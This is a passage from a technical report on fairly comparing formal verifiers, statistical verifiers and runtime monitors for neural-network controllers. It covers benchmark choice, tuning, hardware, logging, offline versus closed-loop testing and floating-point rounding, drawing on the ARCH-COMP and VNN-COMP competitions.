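in metres and seconds. A monitor can check this with one line of arithmetic, while no tool has proved it for the full initial set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification. The initial set may be part of the reason too. In its tightest corner, the spacecraft is 99 m away and moving at 0.396 m/s, with a limit of 0.403 m/s. The margin there is only 0.007 m/s, so a formal tool can afford almost no overestimate and a monitor with any sensible safety cushion will raise an alarm immediately. A statistical verifier could sample the whole set without either problem.

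The other suites have different gaps. Models in ARCH-COMP's falsification category may lack the equations that a formal tool requires. The stochastic category has plenty of randomness, but about half of its tools construct a controller themselves rather than check a learned one. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) list 18 tools and 12 benchmarks, with results for only about a quarter of the possible tool-benchmark pairs. They added simplified benchmarks in 2025 so that tools with no benchmark in common could be compared.

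VNN-COMP has far larger networks, one with 138 million parameters, but no separate plant. Its benchmark on the stability of a controlled quadrotor replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so a proof about that benchmark applies to the approximation.

### Who chooses the benchmarks

Under VNN-COMP's 2026 rules, a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. Every benchmark got at least one. Voting keeps organisers from favouring a tool, but a benchmark that most tools can't handle is unlikely to reach the regular track. In a comparison with three formal tools and one monitor, the same rule would let the formal tools' authors choose all the benchmarks. Letting each family of methods nominate the same number of benchmarks would be fairer.

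Proposers also influence the selection of instances within a benchmark. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026, proposed a benchmark on image classifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team removed all instances where a strong attack found a counterexample and all instances that a basic version of its own method could easily verify. The remaining instances are a reasonable test of whether a formal tool can prove difficult properties but, as the team points out, a bad test of whether its proofs are right, because almost no false properties remain for a faulty tool to verify by mistake. A monitor would likewise have almost no violations to detect.

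The benchmarks for a comparison with a monitor should include some claims that have been proved, some that have been refuted and some that are still open. ACC, the airplane and docking would be a reasonable start.

### Benchmarks changed to suit a tool

Tool developers often use an easier version of a benchmark when their tool cannot handle the original. Sasaki and colleagues disclose several such changes but don't treat them all the same way in their tables.

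| Tool and benchmark | Change | Share of the initial set that remains | Listed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, CartPole | All four ranges cut to 40% | 2.6% | Verified, with an asterisk |
| JuliaReach, quadrotor | Six ranges cut to 1% | One trillionth | Unknown |
| JuliaReach, docking | Two velocity ranges halved | 25% | Unknown |
| Three tools, VerticalCAS | One fixed pilot response per step | 100%, but most pilot choices are missing | Verified or falsified |

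Shrinking several ranges at once quickly reduces the share of the original set that a proof covers. Cutting each of four ranges to 40% of its width leaves 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the original volume. If episodes start uniformly in the original set, CORA's proof therefore guarantees only that the CartPole controller's failure rate is at most 97.4%. Running 299 episodes from the full set without a failure would lower that bound to 1%, at 95% confidence. A table with a tick for the proof and "below 1%" for the episodes would make the proof look stronger, although the episodes would be much more informative about the original claim.

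JuliaReach proved the quadrotor and docking claims for the smaller sets, but both benchmarks were still listed as unknown, which is the better practice. However, the running times next to these entries, 9.5 s and 7.5 s, appear to be for the proofs on the smaller sets, so they are probably not the times JuliaReach needed to give up on the full benchmarks.

A reporting rule would prevent these misunderstandings. The result for the original benchmark stays "unknown". The altered version gets its own name and a separate row that states the change, the share of the original claim it covers, and the running time. The other methods then run on both versions, since the change may affect their scores too. For example, if the monitor raises false alarms only in the outer part of the initial set, removing that part will improve its score. Comparing another method's result on the reduced version with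 the monitor's score on the full version would therefore be unfair.

The VerticalCAS row should read "middle response only" or "worst response only". The pilot's choices have no probabilities, so no percentage describes the change well.

Some changes apply to every tool because the benchmark's proposer made them in advance. One VNN-COMP benchmark comes from databases, where a first network chooses which of several others should answer a query. Tools could not easily handle switching between networks, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace them all. Other proposers built parts of the specification into the network because VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express them. Such changes don't favour one participant over another, but they make the benchmark less like the original system. They can also disadvantage a monitor, which could have handled the original switching easily.

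### What each method is allowed to know

A method that receives more information should usually do better, so the comparison must record what each method received. The simplest ACC monitor uses only two sensor readings, while Xiang's also uses the plant's equations and the network's weights. If the formal tool receives the exact equations, a second monitor should be allowed to use them too. Otherwise, a win for the formal tool may only show that the equations were useful.

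Information can also come from the people who set up a tool. ATheNA, a falsification tool, searches for violations with a score that combines the usual robustness with a formula written by an engineer. For the 2026 competition, the people who set it up wrote a formula for each model and requirement by reverse-engineering the model. One requirement says that a car that shifts into first gear must stay in it for at least 2.5 s. For this requirement, the score used only the handwritten formula, without robustness. The formula guides the search towards 35%, 0% and 50% for the first three throttle settings and towards the hardest possible braking.

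The results in Khandait and colleagues suggest that this knowledge helped on some requirements and hurt on others. With freely shaped inputs, ATheNA found a first-gear violation in five of ten attempts, against one in ten for uniform random sampling. On the corresponding fourth-gear requirement, it found none, while random sampling succeeded three times. ATheNA relied only on a handwritten formula for both gear requirements. To find a violation of a limit on engine speed, random sampling needed about 8 simulations on average and ATheNA needed 179.

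Using prior knowledge with ATheNA was not improper, since the tool exists to let engineers use what they know. The organisers' rule for freely shaped inputs requires settings to be "reasonable" and not to introduce additional knowledge about the solutions. It applies to how a team describes the input signals, and the organisers judge compliance by common sense. The rule does not cover a search formula that nearly spells out a solution, although such a formula can reveal more than any choice of input format.

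Another 2026 entry, GLLMPro, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to propose test inputs. Its prompts contain the requirement, the history of robustness values and the benchmark's original signal names. Many of these benchmarks have been public for years, along with reports on which tools found violations, so GPT-5 may have learned something about the solutions during training. Replacing the signal names with neutral ones would be an easy way to check. The same concern applies to any monitor or verifier that uses a language model trained on public data.

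### Tuning

Most formal tools have settings that trade precision against speed. In 2026, CORA's developers fine-tuned theirs for every benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and for the single pendulum its developers split the initial set into 12 boxes of unequal size. Finding these values presumably took several attempts, which the reported 4 s does not include.

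The organisers have also used the same 12 benchmarks for at least three years. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) already used the previous year's benchmarks. Reusing benchmarks makes progress easy to follow but gives returning teams years to adapt their tools, an advantage a newly added monitor would lack.

The harm from tuning depends on the method. Trying 50 settings on the test problem cannot make a sound tool prove a false claim. It only hides the effort of finding the setting that worked, which makes the tool look easier to use than it is. For a statistical verifier, running several analyses and reporting the most favourable one invalidates the stated confidence level. For a monitor, tuning on the test episodes makes the score unreliable.

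For example, suppose someone tries 20 monitors on a test set with 15 failing episodes. Each monitor misses 20% of failures, and their misses are independent. Any one monitor has a 3.5% chance of catching all 15 by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 51%. Reporting that monitor's result would make its 20% miss rate look like zero. Trying 20 thresholds for a single monitor would have a smaller effect in the same direction, because the results would be less independent.

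Evaluators must choose a monitor's design and thresholds on one set of episodes, freeze them, and then measure the error rates on episodes generated from fresh random seeds. If anyone adjusts the monitor after seeing the test results, the old test episodes become tuning episodes and the monitor needs a new test set.

VNN-COMP applies a similar rule to formal tools. In 2025, participants chose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. For 2026, benchmark proposers are instructed on the VNN-COMP website to include a way of generating instances from a random seed. Teams can thus tune for a type of problem but not for the exact instances. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) gives them about a month for this, with the vote on benchmarks scheduled for 29 May and the final tool scripts for 30 June.

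Teams use this freedom differently. Kaulen and colleagues describe NeuralSAT as working without any tuning, while the NNV team chose its approach separately for each benchmark. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and NNV came fifth. Two tools are too few to show whether tuning helps, but NeuralSAT's result shows that default settings can be competitive.

ARCH-COMP has tried a stricter approach. *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) points out that participants usually know every specification in advance and can fine-tune their tools, whereas outside users lack this expertise and usually keep the default settings. The organisers therefore included secret benchmarks in the category for linear and piecewise linear systems, adding their specifications only just before the evaluation. *ARCH-COMP’25 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Ladner, 2025) had already described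 the experiment as a continuation from the previous year. But only two tools took part in that category's repeatability evaluation in 2026, and the experiment has not spread to neural control.

One obstacle to secret benchmarks is probably the lack of a standard format. A tool can only run on a secret benchmark if it can read the specification without help from its developers, so the neural-control category would first have to replace its plain-text descriptions with machine-readable ones. The organisers could then easily produce secret benchmarks by retraining the ACC network with a new seed, shifting the initial ranges by a few metres and changing the lead car's braking. These variants would also test whether the monitor's thresholds still work for a controller that the monitor's designer has never seen.

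A comparison could also report two results for each method, one with default settings and one after a fixed amount of tuning, such as two working days. The default result is closer to what a new user would get, and the tuned one shows what an expert can achieve.

### Hardware and running times

In the neural-control category, every tool runs on the same server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Teams submit their tools as Docker containers, packages that include all the software a program needs. Holzinger and Ladner explain that this also keeps research code usable, since it often stops working when the libraries it relies on change. The falsification category did not use this system in 2026. Its participants used their own machines and different versions of the software, so their running times are not comparable.

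Time comparisons can be unfair even when every tool runs on the same server. The server's published specification lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can use one to run faster. VNN-COMP instead equalises cost by letting each team choose between cloud computers at about the same price. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and another has 32 cores and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the 32-core computer.

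VNN-COMP also gives no bonus for speed, so every correct answer within the time limit earns the same points. The time limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours. The organisers measure each tool's startup delay on tiny networks and extend its limits accordingly. These rules seem sensible, because small differences in speed often come from the software and have little to do with the method. A partial rework of JuliaReach's code between 2025 and 2026 cut the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14, with the same verdict. A threefold difference between two tools may likewise come only from better-optimised code.

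Elapsed time can also understate the computation used when a tool runs in parallel. CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor in 3,466 s by checking many pieces of the initial set at once. If it kept all 64 cores busy, the proof took about 62 core-hours. JuliaReach, by contrast, processed 240 boxes one after another on one benchmark. Results tables should therefore give both elapsed time and core-hours.

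Monitors need different test hardware. Rozier argues that a supercomputer is unsuitable because a monitor must keep up with the system it observes, within limits on power, weight and cost. An ACC monitor must finish every check within 0.1 s on the car's own processor, so its slowest check matters more than its average. A monitor that usually takes 1 ms but occasionally takes 300 ms would miss three control steps during each slow check, even though its total computing time might be tiny.

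### Simulation budgets

Counting simulations avoids most hardware problems. It works best when simulations take up most of the computing time, as with the models that the falsification tool ARIsTEO is designed for, where a single run can take hours. At one hour each, 1,500 simulations would take about 62 days. For a fast model such as ACC, the count can be misleading, because choosing the next input may take longer than simulating it. GLLMPro's budget, for example, counts only the inputs it runs, not its queries to GPT-5.

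A comparison should also state whether its budget covers each requirement separately or all of them together. The falsification category allows 1,500 simulations per requirement, but ConBO-LS, one of the search methods in the toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo, had 1,500 for all of a model's requirements. The model of a car's automatic transmission has ten requirements, so the other tools could use up to 15,000 simulations on it, ten times as many as ConBO-LS. On the fourth-gear requirement, ConBO-LS succeeded in six of ten attempts, after about 1,000 simulations on average. It might have done better with a separate budget for each requirement. CRLFal had a self-imposed limit of 100 simulations, while Part-X's settings allowed up to 2,000.

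Sharing simulations between requirements is sensible, since one run can provide evidence about all ten requirements. A monitor can also do this by checking ten formulas on the same stream of data. It is fairest to report the total number of simulations for the whole model as well as the number for each requirement.

The simulation budget should include simulations used for tuning. Two of FlexiFal's settings were chosen by trial and error to keep them as small as possible while still finding violations, and that search needed its own simulations. Similarly, if a designer sets a monitor's thresholds on 1,000 simulated episodes, that tuning uses two thirds of a 1,500-episode budget. A statistical verifier with the same budget could run all 1,500 episodes and, if none failed, report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2%.

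### When a one-off proof costs less than a monitor

A verifier's cost arises once for each version of the controller, whereas a monitor's cost arises at every control step for as long as the system operates. If verifying one version takes V core-hours, and the monitor uses c core-hours per step on a fleet that makes n steps a day, the two costs are equal after

V / (c × n) days.

A fleet of 1,000 drones that each fly for one hour a day, with ten control steps per second as in the quadrotor benchmark, makes 36 million steps a day. If a monitor that predicts the next few seconds needs 1 ms per step, it uses 10 core-hours a day across the fleet. At 62 core-hours, CROWN-Reach's proof would use as much computing time as about six days of monitoring. The proof must be redone each time the network is retrained, so it uses less computing time than the monitor only if the operator retrains less often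 than about every six days.

The answer depends strongly on the monitor. A single subtraction and comparison might take a microsecond, which would put the break-even point about 17 years away. The answer also depends on the verifier. A statistical verifier that simulates 299 episodes of 50 steps each, at 10 ms per step, needs only two and a half minutes of computing. On an average day, the predictive monitor uses that much across the fleet in about six minutes.

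These figures count a core-hour on a drone the same as one on a server, which favors the monitor because computing on a drone uses battery power and adds weight. They also leave out the engineers' time, which would probably cost more than 62 core-hours of computing.

The operator still needs a monitor after the break-even point, because the proof covers only the model. But a simpler monitor that checks whether the drone is still within the conditions of the proof could replace the predictive one. If that check takes a microsecond, the replacement saves almost all of the 10 core-hours a day, and the total saved matches the computing time used for the proof in about six days.

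## Recording common logs and checking every verdict

An evaluator who scores a monitor, a statistical verifier and a formal tool on the same episodes needs logs detailed enough to rerun each episode and recompute every verdict. Khandait and colleagues describe a reporting format with this aim, used in ARCH-COMP's falsification category. Participants give the model, the requirement, the initial conditions, the input signal, the verdict they expect and, if they have it, the robustness. The output signal and the times are optional. A comparison with a monitor needs more fields, because alarms depend on the sensor readings and their timing.

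### What to record

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| True state at every step | A sensor error goes unnoticed |
| Observations that the controller and monitor received | Nobody can run a new monitor on the same inputs |
| Action the controller proposed and action the plant carried out | An intervention hides what the controller wanted to do |
| Time of each observation and each alarm | Lead times come out too long |
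| Disturbances and random seeds | A rerun produces a different episode |
| Controller file, simulator settings and software versions | A rerun tests a different system |
| Number format and stored digits | Rounding changes a verdict |

The log should include the acceleration that results from each action as well as the action's name, because the name alone can be misleading. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) studies networks that drive a simulated car on a highway. According to the written specification, the "brake" action always slows the car, but in the simulator's default configuration it only lowers a target speed by one step. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up when it "brakes", because its new target is 15 m/s.

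Software versions can change a network's measured error even when nobody has retrained it. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, reran published steering networks on the test data that came with them. Chauffeur, one of these networks, had a typical steering error of 2.3° instead of the published 1.45°. They attribute the difference to Python and library versions, which the original source had not fully reported.

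Rounding matters most when margins are small. In the tightest corner of the spacecraft-docking benchmark, the speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. Rounded to two decimals, both become 0.40 and the margin disappears. Seventeen significant digits are enough to restore any 64-bit floating-point number exactly, and storage is rarely a reason to keep fewer. An ACC episode with 51 time steps and 20 numbers per step takes about 8 kB in binary form, so 3,000 episodes fit into 25 MB.

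### Splitting the log by episode

Each episode should go whole into the tuning set, the test set or a separate calibration set. Designers use the calibration set only to fix the alarm threshold, for example so that 1% of safe episodes cause an alarm. If an evaluator split the time steps at random instead, the state at 2.0 s might land in the tuning set and the almost identical state at 2.1 s in the test set, and a monitor could score well by memorising episodes. For the same reason, reruns of an episode with another monitor or with the fallback switched on belong in the same set as the original.

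A long log may contain few independent drives or failures. The steering networks' data come from two videos recorded at 20 images per second, with 33,808 images for training and 5,614 for testing. The test set is therefore a single drive of less than five minutes in sunshine. The 3,000 ACC episodes contain 153,000 time steps, but at a failure rate of 0.5%, only about 15 episodes fail. Splitting the episodes equally into three sets would leave about five failures in each, too few to estimate the rate of missed failures precisely.

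Records can also be related by paraphrase. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written laboratory safety rules into runtime monitors for robots. Its data consist of 203 rules, expanded to 812 examples by paraphrasing. When a random 20% of the examples were held out for testing, its best method scored 87.5 out of 100 at reconstructing the condition that the monitor must check. When all the rules from one source, such as safety manuals, were held out, it scored only 20 in one table and 37 in another. Unfamiliar wording probably explains much of the drop. A random split can also put paraphrases of the same rule in both the training and test sets, which would have inflated the higher score.

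### The outcome nobody sees after an intervention

An evaluator can tell from a log whether an alarm came and how long before the violation. This works even for a monitor built after the recording, because it will raise the same alarms on the recorded observations as it would have live, as long as nothing acts on them. The evaluator can't tell from the log whether the fallback would have prevented the violation, because braking at 4.6 s would have changed every later state.

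If the fallback acted, the log does not record what the controller would have done alone. Suppose an ACC log of 3,000 episodes contains 100 alarms, each followed by an intervention and a safe ending, and two failures without an alarm. Based on this log alone, the fallback could have prevented anywhere from 0 to 100 failures.

Silent monitoring, in which the monitor records alarms but nothing acts on them, partly solves this problem. A silent run of the same 3,000 episodes might show that 13 of the 100 alarms preceded a violation and that the other 87 were false. It would also give the lead times, but it would not show whether the fallback works. On a real road, silent monitoring needs a human driver who can take over, and when the driver intervenes, it is again unknown whether a violation would have followed.

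In a simulator, the evaluator can run every episode twice from the same seed, with and without intervention. (Pairing the runs also makes the statistics more precise.) Each pair has one of four results:

| Without intervention | With intervention | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Safe | The fallback prevented a failure |
| Violation | Violation | The alarm was missing or late, or the fallback did not work |
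| Safe | Safe | Any alarm was false |
| Safe | Violation | The intervention caused a failure |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the fallback brakes hard, the car may be hit from behind, and someone who had only the log with intervention might blame the learned controller.

Prebet and colleagues tested the same network with and without a monitor that replaced unsafe actions, in 1,000 simulated trajectories where the car ahead makes an emergency stop. The network crashed in 99.6% of them without the monitor and in none with it. An effect this large would be clear without paired seeds, but most monitors will make a smaller difference.

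Restarting from the same seed doesn't guarantee the same traffic. If one random-number generator supplies both the sensor noise and the other drivers' decisions, a single extra sensor reading after the intervention shifts every later draw. Each source of randomness should have its own generator, or the simulator should draw all disturbances in advance and log them. An unchanged rerun before any intervention can confirm that the simulator reproduces the log.

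Replaying recorded traffic has a different weakness, which is that the other vehicles don't react to the car under test. In the driving benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, they follow trajectories from real roads. If the fallback brakes, a replayed car behind may hit the test car, where a real driver would probably have slowed down. ACC avoids this problem because its lead car brakes the same way whatever the test car does.

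### Offline and online tests of driving networks

Recorded data are much less suitable for testing a controller than for testing a silent monitor because, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out, every scene in real driving follows from the driver's earlier actions, including any mistakes.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online tests of three steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios. In the offline test, each network received prepared images and passed if its steering differed from the reference by less than 2.5° on average. In the online test, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's centre.

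| Network | Passed offline | Of these, failed online | Failed offline | Of these, failed online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 (75%) | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 (76%) | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 (80%) | 24 | 23 |

Scenarios that failed the offline test almost always failed online too. The car stayed in its lane in only two of them, and only because the road was short. Passing offline barely reduced the chance of failing online, since Autumn failed 84% of all scenarios online and 75% of those it had passed offline. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° in every image, but the small errors added up and the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre.

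The offline limit may have been too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° as the steering error that would take a car one metre off course in 2.7 s at 30 km/h. That figure fits a car driving straight at 2.5° to the lane. A car whose wheels stay turned by 2.5° follows a curve and drifts further, so a stricter limit might have caught more of the failures. Still, the rank correlation between steering error and distance from the centre, which doesn't depend on any limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

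They also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, in which the offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, no rule predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy.

Newer offline scores are better at predicting closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for systems that plan a car's path from sensor data. For seven of them, it reports a statistically non-significant rank correlation of −0.36 between the distance from a human driver's path and the closed-loop driving score, but the seven pairs of values in its table give about −0.14. For eight systems, an offline score that also covers collisions, leaving the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score.

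Even so, the system SafeDrive ranked third offline and fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which led to penalties for driving too slowly. The closed-loop score combines safety with progress, so a correlation of 0.90 with it is weak evidence about safety alone. The offline collision score had a correlation of only 0.45.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for such disagreements. Offline tests use states that an expert driver reached, they often penalise valid alternatives, and the other road users don't respond to the controller's actions. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on chance. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that offline tests can't measure recovery from a mistake. Since recovery is the fallback's only function, its success rate must be measured in closed-loop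 runs.

### Testing a proof against logged states

A formal tool analyzes a model rather than a log, but an evaluator can test the reachable set it computes against logged episodes. If an episode starts in the initial set and its disturbances stay within their limits, the true state at each step must lie in the set that the tool computed for that step, and any state outside that set counts as an escape.

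An escape means that the logged system differs from the model or that the tool has a bug. It is easiest to check first whether the episode started outside the initial set, used a different controller file or control period, or exceeded the disturbance limits. If the log contains measured states instead of true ones, sensor noise may be the cause. If none of this applies, rerunning the episode with a smaller integration step shows whether the simulator was too coarse. If the escape persists, the remaining possible causes are an error in the plant equations or a bug in the tool.

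A controller may be safe even if a logged episode escapes. Suppose a tool analyses the discrete-time version of ACC, in which the lead car ends up half a metre too far ahead, while the log comes from the exact equations. An episode that starts at the rear edge of the initial range then escapes, but the margin is large enough that the safety verdict still holds. The evaluator should still stop counting the proof as evidence about the logged system until the tool has repeated it with a model that covers the discrepancy, for instance by adding a small disturbance.

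A log without escapes only weakly supports the model. In this example, about 0.6% of uniformly drawn episodes would escape at the 5 s mark, and 299 random episodes would miss the mismatch about 15% of the time. Starting a few episodes at the edges of the initial set would reveal it immediately. However, if the tool's set were half a metre too wide, no episode would escape. Tools with loose sets pass this test more easily, so the evaluator should also report the width of the sets.

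Prebet and colleagues found several such mismatches. They had proved that, from a certain set of states, braking always prevents a collision with the car ahead, however long the trip. But when they simulated dangerous situations for one of their networks, even an emergency stop ended in a crash in 181 cases in the default traffic and 40 with a braking car ahead. The simulator caused these crashes by approximating the motion in coarse time steps. With finer steps, they disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

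Their runtime protection normally includes a check that each observed change of state fits the model. The simulator deviated from the model so much that this check would have switched the protection off in most states. They replaced the check with one that tests whether the state lies in the set covered by the proof, but still had to relax the speed limits because the simulator occasionally exceeded them. They treat their model as correct and the simulator as wrong, but acknowledge that the reverse may be true in other cases.

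A refutation is easier to check. The evaluator runs the tool's counterexample in the common simulator and logs it like any other episode, but keeps it out of the failure rate because the tool selected it as a counterexample. For their first network, Prebet and colleagues obtained 14,917 input regions that violated the proof's conditions. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes in default traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. A violation means only that a crash is possible if the other car behaves badly, so a region without a simulated crash isn't necessarily an error by the tool.

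### Validation in the 2026 falsification category

ARCH-COMP's falsification category has validated its participants' claims since 2021. A reference checker separate from the tools tests whether each submitted input lies in the permitted range, whether it violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. Khandait and colleagues stress that they found no sign of cheating and that the checks are meant to catch technical and human errors.

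The results list 350 successful attempts for Part-X, the tool that also estimates how much of the input space violates a requirement. The checker confirmed 329 of them. Of the 21 it did not confirm, one was for a requirement on the five cars that chase one another. The other 20 were all ten attempts on each of AFC27 and AFC29, two requirements that limit errors in an engine's air-fuel mixture.

Khandait and colleagues give no cause for these 20, but something seems to have been wrong with the runs. Part-X estimated that between 59% and 73% of inputs violate AFC27. Uniform random sampling found no violation in ten attempts, each with up to 1,500 simulations, which would be practically impossible if more than half of all inputs violated it. For AFC29, random sampling needed 25 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that about 4% of inputs violate it, while Part-X estimated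 23% to 54%. Perhaps the Part-X runs used a different input range or version of the requirements.

Other discrepancies have known causes. FalCAuN, a tool that learns a simplified model of the system, samples signals only at discrete times. One requirement for the chasing cars is that, within every 30 s, the gap between the last two cars must stay at 8 or more for 5 s. FalCAuN sampled the chasing-cars signals every 5 s. If the gap is large enough only from 2 s to 8 s, it stays large for the required 5 s, but of the samples at 0, 5 and 10 s, only the one at 5 s shows a large gap. FalCAuN can therefore report a violation that never happened. Khandait and colleagues had expected some failures of this kind.

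With an "always" requirement such as the one in ACC, the error goes the other way, and a dip between two checks stays hidden. Its size has a limit. If the margin's second derivative never exceeds M in size and the checks are h seconds apart, the margin can fall at most

M × h² / 8

below the lower of the two checked values. With M = 10 m/s² and h = 0.1 s, this is 1.25 cm. An ACC episode whose smallest recorded margin is above that value is safe between the checks as well.

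The checker also rejected inputs from ARIsTEO on AFC27, where the throttle angle must be strictly below 61.2°. Some submitted files contained exactly 61.2 because the export to text had rounded up slightly smaller values. The reporting format limited precision to keep the files at a reasonable size. Rounding can also hide an error. The brake input may be at most 325, so exporting only two decimals would turn a forbidden value of 325.00001 into a valid one.

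Some results remain unchecked because the validation software doesn't support every model and some participants had technical problems with it. A results table should distinguish unchecked results from claims that the checker rejected. The organisers also plan to look for bugs in the checker.

### Keeping the referee separate from the monitor

If a monitor counts the violations in its own test, every violation it misses improves its score. Suppose two monitors are tested on the same set of episodes, in which 100 violations occur. The monitor that detects only 50 of them makes the robot look safer than the one that detects 90.

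Most of LabGuard's violation counts come from such an arrangement. In live simulations of 14 laboratory tasks, the safety layer itself logged between 0.2 and 0.6 violations per episode. There is no corresponding figure for the robot's controller without the layer, because nothing logged violations in that case. Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% of episodes with monitors built with one version of their language model to 23.8% with monitors built with another. The safety layer logged the events in both cases.

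Such a layer can't count hazards for which it has no rule. In a separate replay of 70 scripted unsafe scenarios, 16 involved hazards that the monitors couldn't express, and every version missed them, including one built from perfect rules. The paper also credits the configuration with no safety layer with catching seven of the 70 scenarios, although one would expect zero, and doesn't explain why.

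Yang and colleagues rescored the episodes for one task, pouring a liquid. Violations fell from 2.8 per episode without the safety layer to 0.6 with it. The main text describes the scorer as independent of the safety layer, but according to an appendix, it replayed the episodes through a checker built from compiled monitors. If the checker shares the monitors' rules, it will miss the same violations they do. Collisions also fell, from 1.9 to 0.5 per episode, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

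An independent checker for ACC can be very short because it only computes the robustness from the simulator's true positions and speeds. It should share no code or sensor readings with the monitor, and someone other than the monitor's author should write it. Before using it, the evaluator can test it on episodes with a known answer, such as the one where the car holds its speed and breaks the distance rule after about 6.6 s.

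Known answers are also useful for testing formal tools. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) presents 912 small verification problems with neural-network code. Most of the answers were established by constructing the problem around a known answer or by trying every possible input. On average, eight software verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. About a fifth of their definite verdicts were therefore wrong, which nobody could have seen from the verdicts alone.

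### When the deployed network differs from the proved one

Most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and outputs as real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0, because the inner sum rounds back to −100,000,000. Different processors and libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on the server and in the car.

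Rounding can even break a property that holds exactly in theory. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x. According to the paper, such differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural-network verifiers produce.

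*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the deployed network differs mathematically from the one in the proof. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't fix this, because the car would still run the network with rounded arithmetic. An attacker could design a network that behaves well in theory and badly on particular hardware.

Ordinary rounding is harmless for ACC. If it changed every command by 0.001 m/s², the ego car's position would shift by at most about 1.3 cm in 5 s and the required distance by less than 1 cm, ignoring how the network reacts to these changes. Networks that choose between separate actions are more sensitive. The highway network of Prebet and colleagues brakes, idles or accelerates according to which of three outputs is largest, so when two outputs are almost equal, a small rounding difference can turn braking into accelerating.

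Manino and colleagues found that current software verifiers can't reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so verifying the deployed code directly, though the cleanest solution, is less practical than using the log. The evaluator feeds the logged observations to a high-precision version of the network and records the largest difference from the deployed outputs. The formal tool then repeats its proof, allowing an error somewhat larger than this difference on every output. Where two actions are nearly tied, it must prove that both are safe. An even larger difference might occur on an input that nobody has tried, so a strict proof would also need a mathematical bound on the rounding error.

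Monitors also make rounding errors. One version of the monitor design that Prebet and colleagues used has provably correct machine arithmetic, but they ran theirs in Python without that guarantee. For the simple ACC monitor, raising the alarm a centimetre early would more than cover the rounding error.

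## Setting up the runtime monitor as a baseline

A more demanding method can look good just because the evaluator compared it with a weak or poorly tuned monitor. To avoid this, the evaluator should include several monitors in the comparison, from trivial to fairly advanced, and set all their thresholds by the same procedure.

### Five monitors to include

In ACC, every monitor receives three readings ten times a second: the gap, the ego car's speed and the difference in speed. The two trivial monitors do not use these readings. The never-alarm monitor leaves the learned controller in charge throughout, and the always-alarm monitor hands over to the fallback at the first time step.

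A margin threshold adds a safety cushion to the simple ACC monitor by raising an alarm when the margin falls below a set limit. With a limit of zero, the alarm coincides with the violation, so there is no lead time. The car from earlier that holds 30.2 m/s and breaks the distance rule after 6.6 s still has a margin of about 10 m one second before the violation, so a limit of 10 m would give one second of lead time. But the same limit would keep the alarm on constantly in a car that safely follows at a steady 5 m more than the required distance.

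A short-horizon prediction avoids this problem by taking into account how fast the margin is changing. The monitor projects the margin two seconds ahead and raises an alarm if

margin + 2 × rate of change < 0.

The steady follower's margin doesn't change, so it causes no alarm. For the car that holds its speed, the margin at 5.0 s is about 14.7 m and shrinking at 7.4 m/s, so the monitor raises the alarm then, 1.6 s before the violation. The projection assumes constant speeds although the lead car is still braking, which shortens the lead time by 0.4 s. Including the lead car's acceleration would recover this time, but the monitor would have to estimate that acceleration from noisy readings.

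A calibrated learned predictor uses data instead of the equation. For each time step of the tuning episodes, the designer computes the smallest margin over the following two seconds, then trains a model to predict it from the last few observations. On separate episodes, the designer measures how often and by how much the predictions were too high, and chooses a correction large enough to cover most of these errors. While the car drives, the monitor subtracts the correction from each prediction and raises an alarm if the result is negative.

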